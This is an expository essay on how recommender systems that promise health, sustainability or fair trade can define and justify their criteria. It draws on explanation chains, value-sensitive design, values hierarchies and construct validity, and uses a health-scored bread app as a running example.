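# How a recommender system that promises health, sustainability or fair trade defines and justifies its criteria

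## What it means for a recommender to have an ethical agenda

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection to show a person. Online shops, music services and video sites use such systems. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) breaks the task into three steps: predict how relevant each item is to the user, rank the items by that score, and present the top of the list.

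Most recommenders suggest whatever the user will probably enjoy or buy. Some are openly designed to recommend healthy food, goods with a low environmental impact or fairly traded coffee instead. Someone who follows these recommendations relies on the makers both to get the facts about each product right and to decide what "healthy" or "fair" means. That decision is usually much harder to see, and the makers need criteria for it that they can justify.

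### Items, scores and a list

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, give the usual formal description of recommendation. U is the set of all users, and I is the set of all items the system could recommend. A utility function f assigns a value f(u, i) to each pair of user u and item i. The system recommends to user u the item with the highest f(u, i), or the N highest when it has a list to fill.

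Nearly all the engineering goes into f. GroupLens, an influential news recommender from 1994, estimated it from other people's ratings. In an example from Castells and Jannach, one user has rated three items 3, 4 and 3. Another user gave two of those items the same ratings as the first user, and gave a 5 to an item the first user has not rated. A system like GroupLens treats the agreement as a sign of similar taste and moves that item up the first user's list. Engineers call this collaborative filtering. The main alternative, content-based filtering, recommends items that resemble what the user liked before.

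Both methods need data about the individual. A recommender can also work without such data by sorting items by popularity, novelty, price or distance, as Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ethical and legal considerations for nutrition virtual coaches*. In the notation above, f(u, i) then becomes g(i) because the function no longer depends on the user, and everyone who asks from the same place gets the same ranking.

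Definitions differ on whether such a system counts as a recommender. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, reserve the term for algorithms that use collaborative or content-based filtering, which would exclude an app that gives everyone the same health score for the same yoghurt. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text from the Council of the European Union, covers any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information, prioritise it or determine its order, and doesn't mention personal data. This broader definition is more helpful here because several of the best-known apps that promise a value give each product the same score for every user.

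A recommender's algorithms do not determine what a high score means. Castells and Jannach note that designers must choose the criteria for selecting and ranking items before they implement any algorithm, and that for years ratings served as a proxy for utility. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something that can't be measured directly. Designers of a health recommender replace ratings with a different proxy.

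### The agenda

An ethical agenda is a value that a recommender's makers openly promise it will serve. The term comes from *Ethics of Food Recommender Applications* (Karpati, Najjar and Ambrossio, 2020), a conference paper from the University of Luxembourg. Its examples include three Swedish apps (a Fairtrade app, Shopgun and GreenGuide) that steer people towards "ethical" purchases or greener habits, and Yuka, which scans food products and rates their effect on health. The label "ethical" is loose, since the paper's list of possible promises includes "green", "best value" and products that make your skin beautiful.

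Having an ethical agenda is different from being built according to ethical guidelines. Karpati and colleagues cite a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, of which 73 mentioned transparency, 68 justice and fairness, and 47 privacy. A film recommender could follow all of these principles and still aim only to suggest films people enjoy. An app could also sincerely promote fair-trade goods while leaking its users' data.

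Filters for offensive content differ from an ethical agenda in that they remove items from a list ordered by other criteria, whereas an agenda determines the order. Milano and colleagues describe one proposal for an "ethical database" of a region's accepted cultural norms, which screens what the system may recommend, and another for a filter that users adjust to their own convictions. Karpati and colleagues add that the designer of a filter has to deal with users' differing convictions before anyone has chosen a particular set of values. The makers of an app with an ethical agenda have already chosen the values it will promote.

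Content moderation and recommendation overlap. The Council of the European Union text defines them separately, yet it counts demotion as a form of moderation, and demotion changes the order of a list. A system's purpose is a better guide to whether it has an ethical agenda. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024) imagines a social network whose algorithm learns that hateful posts attract comments, so the company has to limit such posts. The paper contrasts this company, which is avoiding a harm, with a system whose main purpose is a social benefit, and insists that the goal is what matters, whatever the domain. An ordinary online shop moves towards the second kind of system when it ranks sustainable alternatives higher, and it may still make money.

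Other recommenders only predict what people will like. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe the field's dominant account, in which the system estimates a user's preferences and a recommendation is good for the user because it satisfies them. They consider this account defective because the field has no coherent theory of how preference, choice and welfare relate. In *Food Recommender Systems*, Elsweiler, Hauptmann and Trattner report evidence that standard algorithms tend to reinforce current eating habits. A system may accurately predict that someone who buys crisps will like more crisps, and recommend them for that reason.

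A recommender that serves a social value has an ethical agenda only once somebody announces that value. Heitz, in *Classification of Normative Recommender Systems*, uses "normative" for systems that optimise for values from outside the system, such as diversity of opinion in the news, in place of accuracy or click rates. A news site could do that without telling its readers, who would then have no stated commitment to hold it to. The same requirement applies to both categories in *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes social benefits that come along with good matching from social objectives that designers add to a system or build it around.

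### What changes when everyone gets the same list

Karpati and colleagues found that the popular food apps on the European market did not personalise, which they thought changed the nature of the offer. An ordinary recommender promises that "whatever you like, you will be able to find it, efficiently", whereas the food apps promise that users who happen to share a set of food preferences, mostly the makers' own, will find products that satisfy those preferences.

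Karpati and colleagues started from a survey by Milano and colleagues, who had narrowed 533 results from five databases to 37 works on the ethics of recommenders. The survey classifies problems by whether a system reduces somebody's utility or violates their rights, and by whether the harm is immediate or a future risk. Leaking personal data, for instance, is a risk to rights. Milano and colleagues mainly criticise the literature for focusing almost entirely on the people who receive recommendations and rarely considering providers or society at large. They also identify six areas of concern, and Karpati and colleagues examined how much of each remains without personalisation.

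| Concern | In recommenders generally (Milano and colleagues) | In food apps without personalisation (Karpati and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical content | Items that clash with a user's culture or convictions | Makers and users have already committed to a set of values |
| Privacy | Collecting, storing and drawing inferences from personal data | No trade-off between accuracy and privacy; ordinary data protection still applies |
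| Autonomy and identity | Nudging, addictive design, profiles in which users cannot recognise themselves | No profiling, but users should know how the app earns its money |
| Opacity | Users cannot see why the system treats an item as relevant to them | Users cannot see what the promised value means or how the makers apply it |
| Fairness | Recommendations that reproduce social biases | Fair treatment of manufacturers: open criteria, up-to-date data |
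| Polarisation and manipulation | Filter bubbles, targeted propaganda | A value that makers promote in name only; distorted standards for the food industry |

Privacy and profiling shrink, and opacity moves to the centre.

Karpati and colleagues attribute "value-neutrality" to ordinary recommenders, but Milano and colleagues, whose survey they build on, write that "any recommendation is a nudging, and any nudging embeds values". Khosrowi and Beck would presumably agree, since they argue that the usual justification for recommenders already rests on a view about welfare. It seems more accurate to say that ordinary recommenders leave their values implicit while the food apps advertise theirs, which doesn't affect the point about the promise.

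Personalisation and an ethical agenda are separate properties. The two were correlated in the European food apps of 2020, but a recommender can hold a great deal of data about its user and still promise health. Calvaresi, Najjar and colleagues discuss nutrition coaches that do this. The makers of such a system still have a duty to explain the value it promises. That duty is, if anything, greater, because "healthy" may now mean something different for each user.

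### The explanation chain

The paper's central example is an app that recommends bread. If the app promises the cheapest kilogram within half a mile, two programmers working separately should arrive at the same loaf, because price, weight and distance can all be looked up. If it promises the healthiest bread, the programmers have to decide whether to consider salt, fibre, additives or some mixture, and they could recommend different loaves without either making a mistake. Karpati and colleagues therefore want users to commit to "the empirically well-defined concept rather than simply committing to the phrase".

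Their tool for this is a chain of explanations. They call it a five-step scheme, with the phrase itself as step zero:

0. The phrase: "healthy", "green", "best value" and so on.
1. What are the criteria for a product to count as such?
2. Who claims that these criteria are necessary and sufficient?
3. On what basis should users trust them on this matter?
4. What other objectives bear on the recommendation, what is their purpose for the user, and what are their consequences?
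5. How do those objectives affect the process of recommendation, and how does the system balance them against the ethical agenda?

Suppose a shopping app advertises "the healthiest bread near you". In step 1, its makers might define this as bread with more than 6 g of fibre and less than 1 g of salt per 100 g (the numbers are invented). Users could then check whether a loaf meets the thresholds, but not whether the thresholds are a good measure of health. In step 2, the makers would name a person, such as a dietitian the company hired. In step 3, they would provide the dietitian's qualifications and the studies behind the numbers. In step 4, they would disclose that the company earns a commission from certain bakeries and prefers loaves that are in stock. In step 5, they would have to disclose that a commission can lift a loaf above a healthier one.

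Steps 4 and 5 matter ethically because the earlier answers can mislead without them. Even a flawless health score does not explain a list that is sorted by something else. Karpati and colleagues criticized Yuka partly because the app did not rank its suggested alternatives by their scores. They also think that if an app urges people to consume less but earns its money from advertising, its makers should tell users how they reconcile the two.

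People take advice about food from friends without asking for a methodology, but they have more reason to want one from a recommender. Researchers have long compared recommenders to word of mouth, starting with collaborative filtering, where the advice does in a sense come from other people. Milano and colleagues found a weakness in this comparison. Friends' advice works through trust and shared experience, but users of a recommender know neither who the other users are nor how the system models them.

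Karpati and colleagues give two reasons why the comparison with word of mouth fails for food apps. First, people normally judge whether to trust an adviser by dealing with them, which they can't do with an app. Second, even when word of mouth is impersonal, the person passing on a tip has not usually built a system for giving tips, and such a system costs money to run even if nobody wants a profit from it. They conclude that users should regard these apps as slightly closer to advertisements. When an app scores products by fixed rules, the advice comes only from its makers, without even like-minded strangers behind it. This is presumably why two steps of the chain cover who vouches for the criteria and why anyone should believe them.

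The chain is a proposal, not an established standard. Karpati and colleagues argued for it in a seven-page paper and applied it to one app. They did not test it on users, and they left its translation into law to later research. They call it necessary for avoiding opacity, but concede that how much explanation to give is one of the harder questions, and they do not settle it. Researchers have not converged on this remedy either. For opacity in food recommenders, Calvaresi and colleagues suggest explainable predictors, models whose outputs people can trace back to their inputs. These would tell a shopper why a loaf scored 70, but not whether the score measures health, a question the chain at least raises.

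The chain is also a demand for disclosure, so makers can satisfy it with bad answers. Karpati and colleagues readily accept this: if an app's idea of healthy food rests on the hunches of "Grandma Gourmet", the makers should say so. They worry more that nobody will read the answers. A catchy word attracts more users than an account of how the makers interpret it, so companies have a reason to make the required explanations as inaccessible as they can get away with. Karpati and colleagues therefore also want independent experts and representatives of the public to have a part in these systems.

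## From a value word to a design requirement

The explanation chain requires the makers of a food app to state their criteria, so they first have to turn the word "healthy" into something a programmer can check. The best-known method for this is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Designers have applied it to energy systems, care robots and recommenders.

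### Value-sensitive design

The method combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual part, they work out what a value could mean and whom the technology affects. In the empirical part, they find out how those people understand the value and how much it matters to them. In the technical part, they examine how particular features support or undermine it. Designers of an app that promises the healthiest bread nearby would define "healthy", interview shoppers and bakers, and check, for example, whether sorting first by distance pushes the healthiest loaves off the screen.

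In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) carried out the conceptual and empirical investigations for recommenders on commerce platforms. They drew up a list of values from earlier literature, revised it with two focus groups, and interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners. *Towards Recommendations for Value Sensitive Sustainable Consumption* is closer to a technical investigation. It treats sustainable shopping as an optimisation problem in which each objective is either a sustainability goal or one of the shopper's own values, and evaluates the recommendations on synthetic data.

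The people whose values count are called stakeholders. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, explains the usual division between direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. Shoppers are direct stakeholders of the bread app. Their children, who eat the bread they buy, are indirect stakeholders, and so is a baker who has never opened the app but loses customers because of a low score.

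Friedman and her co-author David Hendry define values broadly as what people find important in life, with an emphasis on morality. Van de Poel thinks designers should handle this definition with care, because some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, and that doesn't make discrimination valuable. He prefers to think of values as what we have reason to value, whether or not we actually do. In his slides for KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, he tests whether a property gives us some reason to respond positively to the thing that has it, though other reasons may outweigh it. A car's safety gives us such a reason, while its being red probably doesn't. "Healthy" clearly passes this test.

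### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel distinguishes two operations that make value words such as "privacy" or "health" usable in design. Conceptualisation clarifies a value's meaning by defining or analysing it, largely independently of context. Specification translates the value into more concrete norms and requirements for a particular context.

What a health app must do to protect privacy depends on how its designers understand privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users can decide who sees what, and change their minds later. A third conception, contextual integrity, holds that data should flow only where people find it appropriate, for example to a doctor but not to an employer. Designers who adopt it have to establish these norms beforehand and build them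 into the app. All three apps would protect "privacy", but their databases and screens would differ. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, think that politicians and engineers often overlook how requirements depend on the chosen conception.

Van de Poel's tool for specification is the values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Each level can have sublevels. A norm expresses what it takes to pursue or respect a value in a given context, and a design requirement is concrete enough to guide the builders. Designers move down the hierarchy by specification and back up by asking of each requirement, "for the sake of what?"

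Take "healthy" as the value, "limits the risk of diet-related disease" as the norm, and "at most 1 g of salt per 100 g" as the requirement (the number is invented). Getting from top to bottom takes at least four decisions:

| Decision | Choice made | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What should healthy food do? | Limit the risk of diet-related disease | Help people feel active and rested from day to day |
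| What in the food matters most for that? | Salt | Fibre |
| How should the app measure it? | Grams per 100 g | Grams per usual portion |
| When does a product qualify? | At 1 g or less, pass or fail | No cut-off, but a score that falls as salt rises |

Facts help with some of these decisions. Too much salt raises blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease and stroke, so there is good reason to limit salt. But a diet with plenty of fibre also lowers the risk of heart disease. Someone who accepts this evidence still has to decide whether an app should rate food on salt, fibre or both, and if both, how to combine them.

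The choice of unit can change whether a product meets the requirement. A sauce might contain 10 g of salt per 100 g and be used 5 g at a time, while a bread contains 0.9 g per 100 g and someone eats 200 g of it a day. Measured per 100 g, the sauce fails and the bread passes, although a portion of the sauce contains 0.5 g of salt and the day's bread contains 1.8 g. Measuring by portion would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide what a usual portion is, and manufacturers would have an interest in keeping it small.

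Specification is a judgement rather than a deduction, because a competent dietitian could accept the value and the facts and still choose the alternative in any row without contradicting herself. The choices aren't arbitrary, though, since people can support them with better or worse reasons. A limit on how dark the crust may be, for example, would serve health badly, and the makers could say why. It therefore makes sense to ask app makers for their reasons. Whether the finished requirement picks out healthier bread is a separate question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture.

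To check an existing requirement, a designer can work upwards from it, asking at each step what it is for. The reason to limit salt is to lower blood pressure, the reason to lower blood pressure is to reduce disease, and the reason to reduce disease is health. The questions end at something valuable for its own sake. Van de Poel's examples of such values, in the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, include human well-being and beauty, so one could put well-being above health.

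A criterion doesn't always follow clearly from the advertised value. If the app also marks down bread with artificial colourings, its makers might be trying to prevent disease, in which case they need evidence about those colourings. Or they might think food should be natural, which is a different value from the one they advertised. They might also have chosen salt as a criterion only because every label states it. That is a practical reason to choose salt over something harder to look up, but it doesn't show that salt matters for health.

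The Amsterdam Economic Board's article comes from a discussion of how to apply Tada, a set of values for digital technology. It recommends that designers record how they turn values into requirements so that they can account for their decisions later, and one participant suggested keeping the record online and updating it over time. For an app with an ethical agenda, such a record would be a good answer to the chain's question about criteria. A record like the table above shows users the options the makers rejected as well as the thresholds they chose.

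People can disagree at every level. Van de Poel distinguishes disputes about whether a value is relevant, how important it is compared with others, how to conceive of it and how to specify it. Two dietitians who argue over salt and fibre may disagree only about how to specify health.

He also suggests using the looseness of specification to resolve conflicts between values. If all the cheap loaves fail the salt limit, designers who care about both health and affordability can look for another adequate specification of health that some cheap loaves meet. This respecification, as he calls it, is sensible, but a company could use the same freedom to pick whichever definition of "healthy" its partner bakeries already satisfy. The two cases differ in whether the new specification is still adequate to the value, and outsiders can judge that only if they know what it replaced.

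### Lists of values for recommenders

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024), Stray, Halevy and colleagues made the most influential attempt to apply this method to recommenders. They come from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. They began with four existing compilations: a survey of AI ethics documents, a large BBC study of users, a set of well-being metrics and an engineering standard for ethical design. They then invited members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of about 100 organisations, to discuss the draft list.

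About 40 people came. Of the 29 who identified themselves beforehand, 14 worked in civil society, 8 in industry and 7 in academia. Almost all participants were based in the United States. Stray and colleagues expected this bias and added ideas from feminist ethics of care, African philosophy and a list of global virtues.

The published list by Stray and colleagues has 32 values in six groups, from usefulness and privacy to "inspiration, awe". Their 2022 preprint had 31 and did not include entertainment as a value. They aimed for values more specific than "do good" but more general than a particular metric. For each value they give an interpretation, an example indicator and an example design, so each entry is a sketch of what van de Poel calls a values hierarchy.

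The entries show how much a specification can depend on who has the value in mind. For physical health, the example indicator is a World Health Organization questionnaire with statements such as "I have felt active and vigorous". This corresponds to the alternative in the first row of the bread table, since it measures people, whereas a food app scores products. For environmental sustainability, the indicator is a product's carbon footprint, which is much closer to what a green shopping app would use. For "labor", the example is a system that shows users jobs they would want. It doesn't cover the pay of the people who grow the coffee, which is the labor issue relevant to fair trade.

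This is partly because Stray and colleagues concentrate on social media, news and streaming. They say that in their workshop and in the literature, societal values such as environmental sustainability did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms, though they don't conclude that platforms shouldn't promote them. A maker of a green or fair-trade recommender can use the list to remember other values at stake, such as privacy and control, but will find little help with the promised value itself.

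Stray and colleagues also describe how a company might build a value into a working system, using political diversity in news as their example. The company's team first looks into how promoting diversity could backfire. It then writes a question for human raters, roughly whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and trains a model to predict their answers. The team adds the model to the ranking, tests it on a small group of users, and limits how much later changes to the product may reduce diversity.

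The plan depends on the assumptions that users currently see too little diversity and that seeing more makes them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence for both mixed. They note that product teams typically choose the metrics, and that whoever defines a metric has considerable influence over what the recommender does.

### A checklist from Slovakia

KInIT, a Slovak research institute, recently used the method to produce a list of concrete features with an e-commerce partner. Kompan (2026), *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*, starts from the 31 values in the preprint. The researchers sorted everyone the recommender might affect by how strongly it affected their values and how much influence they had over its design. When they then recruited participants, they paid particular attention to people who were strongly affected and usually underrepresented.

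Participants rated each of the 31 values on a five-point scale, which gave a top ten for each group. The researchers used these to write scenarios in which several values conflicted, and discussed them in separate three-hour workshops with the company's representatives, external stakeholders and technical collaborators. They then noted from the recordings which values people appealed to, the norms these implied, the requirements that followed and where expectations clashed. They organised the results using a simplified version of van de Poel's hierarchy with a fourth level, technical solutions, at the bottom.

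According to KInIT's *Project HERMES*, a summary of the same project, business participants emphasised the organisation's goals and efficiency, while external participants emphasised user well-being, effects on society and ethical safeguards. Developers preferred values they could turn into features, such as transparency, accuracy and explainability. This suggests that a development team left to itself will tend to choose values it already knows how to implement, which matters for any recommender that promises health or fairness. Kompan does not state how many people took part and describes the differences between groups only in general terms, so this is a plausible pattern from one case rather than a measured effect.

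The resulting checklist has 23 requirements, and Kompan applied it to the travel site Booking.com and the Slovak bookshop Martinus.sk. Booking.com met 6 and failed 8, while Martinus.sk met 5 and failed 11. Kompan marked the remaining 9 and 7 "N/A", explaining that some items need inside knowledge of the platform. For both sites, these include whether the recommender avoids paid content that conflicts with users' interests. The assessment could not settle this, although it is the kind of information that makers are meant to disclose under the explanation chain.

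Some requirements have lost much of the value they were derived from. One is for "simple explanations", with "you might also like ..." as an example, and both sites meet it. A user seems to learn little from that phrase. Asking "for the sake of what?" would presumably trace the requirement back to transparency and show that it barely serves that value. Other requirements are in tension with each other. One would make users register before seeing certain content, and another would give them an incognito mode.

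None of the checklist's 23 items covers whether a product is healthy, green or fairly made. This is not a flaw, since the checklist is meant for general e-commerce.

By "validated" in the title, Kompan means that stakeholders went over the checklist in the workshops. This is evidence that they found it acceptable, but not that a shop with these features serves their values better. Van de Poel regards this as a gap in the whole field. He knows of no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the values its designers intended, and of few good examples of projects that addressed several values from start to finish and then evaluated the result systematically.

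### Which values should count?

Critics have long complained that value-sensitive design lacks a normative basis, because designers learn how to identify stakeholders' values and turn them into requirements, but not which values should take priority. Other critics object that the method assumes universal values too readily. Van de Poel takes both complaints as a sign that designers work amid disagreement and moral uncertainty, and he thinks committing the method to one moral theory would be undesirable. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) similarly argues for a pluralist grounding, because different ethical theories draw attention to different aspects of a technology.

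Van de Poel also points out that people can agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reasons for it, an idea he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. A doctor might support the salt limit because it prevents strokes, and a health insurer because treating strokes is expensive.

These are good reasons not to build a single theory into the method, but they don't settle what to do when the theories or the stakeholders still disagree and somebody has to decide. A vote or an average rating doesn't work as a moral argument, given van de Poel's distinction between what people find important and what is valuable. He also acknowledges that powerful participants in a negotiation may get a compromise that suits them and leaves out marginalised people or future generations. Stray and colleagues' process starts after a company has chosen a value, and they call the choice itself a major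 open problem.

Makers of a recommender with an ethical agenda avoid part of the objection because they have publicly chosen their value. The objection still applies to how they define it. "Healthy" can refer to preventing disease or to feeling well, and the makers must choose between the two. This is one reason to include in the chain the question of who backs the criteria.

### Should algorithms evaluate at all?

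In *Recommending Ourselves to Death* (2023), the philosopher Scott Robbins makes the more radical argument that recommenders based on machine learning are likely to get evaluative questions wrong, and that their mistakes then change how people evaluate. His main examples are judgements about people, such as whom to hire.

Robbins names four sources of distortion. Machine learning relies on past standards, so Amazon's experimental hiring tool learned from earlier decisions that favoured men. It can use only machine-readable information, so it may register a two-year gap in a CV but not the dying relative who was the reason for it. It needs a proxy for "good", such as clicks or purchases. If an algorithm recommends French fries and he orders them, Robbins writes, this doesn't show that they were good for him. Its reasons are also hidden, so you can't ask it why, as you would before acting on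 a friend's advice to quit your job.

The second half of Robbins's argument is that algorithms can influence people's standards. YouTube introduced an algorithm meant to keep users engaged by predicting which recommendations would "expand their tastes". Robbins imagines a hiring committee member whose five favourite candidates include none of the algorithm's five. This person might decide that the algorithm is wrong, or start to adjust their own standards without noticing. Since people's choices become new training data, control over the standards could gradually pass from people to machines. Robbins has no objection to algorithms that help us bring about a world we have chosen, but writes that they "should never determine it".

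People's reasons are often hidden too, even from themselves. Robbins answers that a machine that merely reproduces this problem isn't worth the money and environmental harm. Institutions can also correct for known human weaknesses, and a person, unlike a machine, can take moral and legal responsibility for a decision.

Much of this doesn't apply to a food app with fixed, published rules. People decided that salt matters and where the limit lies, and the software only looks up the number. Robbins recommends this division of labour, and a values hierarchy is a reasonable way to do the human part. Two of his worries remain. The first is that salt per 100 g is a proxy, chosen partly because it is printed on labels, and the app doesn't account for the rest of the user's diet. The second is the app's influence on users' standards, which may even be stronger than in his examples, since someone who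 scans every loaf for a health score could easily come to think that "healthy" means whatever scores well.

His objection applies fully once the makers stop writing the rules themselves. They might ask dietitians to rate a few thousand products and train a model to imitate the ratings, as the news team in Stray and colleagues' example does for diversity. The model might match the dietitians' ratings more often than any simple threshold would. But the decisions about salt, fibre and portions would now be in its parameters, and the makers could no longer list the rejected alternatives because they would never have considered them individually.

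## When criteria are necessary, sufficient and valid

In the second step of the explanation chain, the makers of a recommender name who claims that their criteria are "necessary and sufficient". These are two separate, strong claims. A criterion is necessary for being healthy if nothing is healthy without meeting it. It is sufficient if everything that meets it is healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, who by tradition are all and only the people born within the sound of London's Bow Bells. Being born there is therefore both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

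The invented rule for healthy bread sets two criteria: more than 6 g of fibre and less than 1 g of salt per 100 g. If both are necessary, a loaf with 5.9 g of fibre isn't healthy, whatever else is in it. If together they are sufficient, a loaf with 7 g of fibre and 0.9 g of salt is healthy even if a fifth of it is sugar. Few dietitians would agree with either conclusion.

### Salmon and sweet cereal

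A criterion is not necessary if even one good item fails it, and it is not sufficient if even one bad item passes it.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) old legal definition of "healthy" excluded some healthy foods and admitted some unhealthy ones. From 1994, manufacturers could use the word on a food only if it stayed within limits for total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium, and supplied at least 10% of the recommended daily amount of one useful nutrient, such as iron, vitamin C or fibre. *Food Labeling* (2024), the FDA rule that replaced this definition, acknowledges that salmon failed because of its fat. Some foods high in added sugar passed because the old definition set no limit on sugar. The National Law Review lists white bread and heavily sweetened cereal and yogurt among them.

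The two errors need different fixes. The FDA had to relax or drop a criterion to include salmon, and add one to exclude the cereal.

A counterexample works only if people are more confident about the example than about the rule. The FDA could treat the exclusion of salmon as a mistake because nutrition science and federal dietary advice had changed since 1994. Someone who still thought that fat itself was the problem would have accepted the exclusion and kept the rule. An app's makers could also rule out counterexamples by defining "healthy" as whatever passes their test. Their criteria would then be necessary and sufficient by definition, but people who installed the app to protect their hearts would have no reason to care about the result.

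Saying that a food is healthy "if" it meets a criterion is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the ambiguity with the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar." Perhaps Solange's contributions make seminars good, or perhaps she is good at choosing which ones to attend. Likewise, meeting a criterion can make a food healthier or only indicate that it is healthy. Cutting salt helps to make bread healthier, while a short list of ingredients doesn't itself improve anyone's health but might be a sign of a better loaf. Makers of a recommender system can reasonably use both kinds of criteria, but they need different evidence for each, and the difference becomes important once bakers start aiming at the criteria.

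### Do "healthy" and "green" have such conditions at all?

Most words are harder to define than "Cockney". D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, point out that "healthy", as applied to people, comes in degrees and has several dimensions, such as cardiovascular health, musculoskeletal health and freedom from disease. This makes the word vague, because it is unclear both how healthy someone has to be to count as healthy and how the dimensions combine.

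Because of the second problem, "healthier" is vague too. In their example, Bill has great musculoskeletal health and a mediocre heart. They compare him with a long series of possible Suzys, all with somewhat worse musculoskeletal health than his and each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there is no obvious point where this changes. One could build a similar series of loaves by trading salt against fibre, or of detergents by trading carbon emissions against water pollution. Makers therefore don't avoid the vagueness of "healthy" or "green" by promising only "healthier" or "greener".

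Many comparisons remain clear. D'Ambrosio and Hedden count a comparison as determinately true when it holds under every admissible way of combining the dimensions. A loaf with less salt, less sugar and more fibre than an otherwise similar loaf is healthier however one weighs the three.

Other concepts are contested, which means that people have different ideas of what the concept is about, whereas those who disagree about a vague concept may differ only over where its boundaries lie. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) illustrate this with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer called it fair because Black and white defendants with a high score were equally likely to reoffend. When reoffending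 rates differ between the groups, a system like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the parties were using mathematics to argue about values. They don't require everyone to agree on a concept before it is measured, but they want the people measuring it to state which understanding they have chosen.

### Claims that makers can defend

The FDA says that failing its new test does not make a food "unhealthy", and that foods that pass can be the foundation of a healthy diet. The agency therefore doesn't claim that meeting its criteria is necessary for a food to be healthy, and it claims only cautiously that meeting them is sufficient.

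This works for a label because a manufacturer can leave the word off a food that doesn't qualify. About 5% of packaged foods in the United States carry it. A recommender that ranks every loaf in the shop also has to rank the ones that don't qualify, and users will read a low position as a negative judgment. Its makers therefore need a claim that covers the whole list. They could defend the claim that, for a stated purpose such as preventing heart disease, products near the top are usually better than products near the bottom, while small differences in score mean little. A single exception like salmon doesn't refute this, but a pattern of such exceptions would. Testing the claim takes more than finding counterexamples, and social scientists have well-developed tools for it.

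### Measuring what nobody can observe

Jacobs and Wallach brought these tools to computer science. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or the healthiness of a food. Researchers measure a construct by operationalising it, which means choosing observable properties and specifying how they relate to it. The simplest way is to use one property as a proxy. For example, the crudest model of a person's socioeconomic status, s, equates it with their income, i, so that s = i. This model underestimates the status of an artist with great wealth but a low income.

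The observations also contain errors. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of someone's height as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ the error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches h. On dating websites, though, both sexes overstate their height, men more than women, and averaging doesn't remove this error. A food app that collects label data from thousands of users can average out their typing mistakes, but not a salt figure that the manufacturer has understated.

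A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach stress test-retest reliability, meaning that the result stays the same over time as long as the construct does. They describe Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next in a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. Presumably his teaching had not changed that much. A fixed formula for scoring bread passes this test easily if its data are sound. Its scores can also be too stable. Karpati and colleagues point out that manufacturers may change a recipe without changing the barcode, so an app can keep showing the old recipe's score.

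A reliable measure can consistently measure the wrong thing, in which case it lacks construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, and the tests in the right-hand column apply them to a health score for food.

| Validity | What it requires | Test for a product score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | Do lentils score higher than doughnuts? |
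| Content | The measure covers the relevant aspects of the construct, and only those | Does the score ignore anything that matters for the promised kind of health? |
| Convergent | The results agree with measures that researchers have already validated | Does the score rank foods much as an established one does, and can the makers justify the exceptions? |
| Discriminant | The results don't track some other construct | Does the score follow price or brand more closely than health would explain? |
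| Predictive | The results predict related facts that did not go into the measure | Do people who buy high-scoring food have lower blood pressure? |
| Hypothesis | The results support accepted or interesting hypotheses about the construct | Do the scores bear out the known link between better diets and longer lives? |
| Consequential | Using the measure has acceptable effects | Do people eat better once they have the score? |

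Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurry. They also stress that validity is a matter of degree, so makers who call their score "validated" should say which of these tests it passed and how well.

The tests differ greatly in strength. Checking that a score puts lentils above doughnuts is a weak test, because almost any score that includes sugar will pass. Convergent validity is also limited evidence, because two measures can agree by sharing a flaw. COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that count arrests as crimes, and all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two food apps that rely on the nutrition table will likewise agree about many products, and both will miss what the table omits. There is also no unified standard for the healthiness of foods or recipes, according to *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender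 Systems* (2024), a survey of the field. Researchers use different benchmarks, including guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), British traffic-light ratings and Nutri-Score, a front-of-pack grade from A to E.

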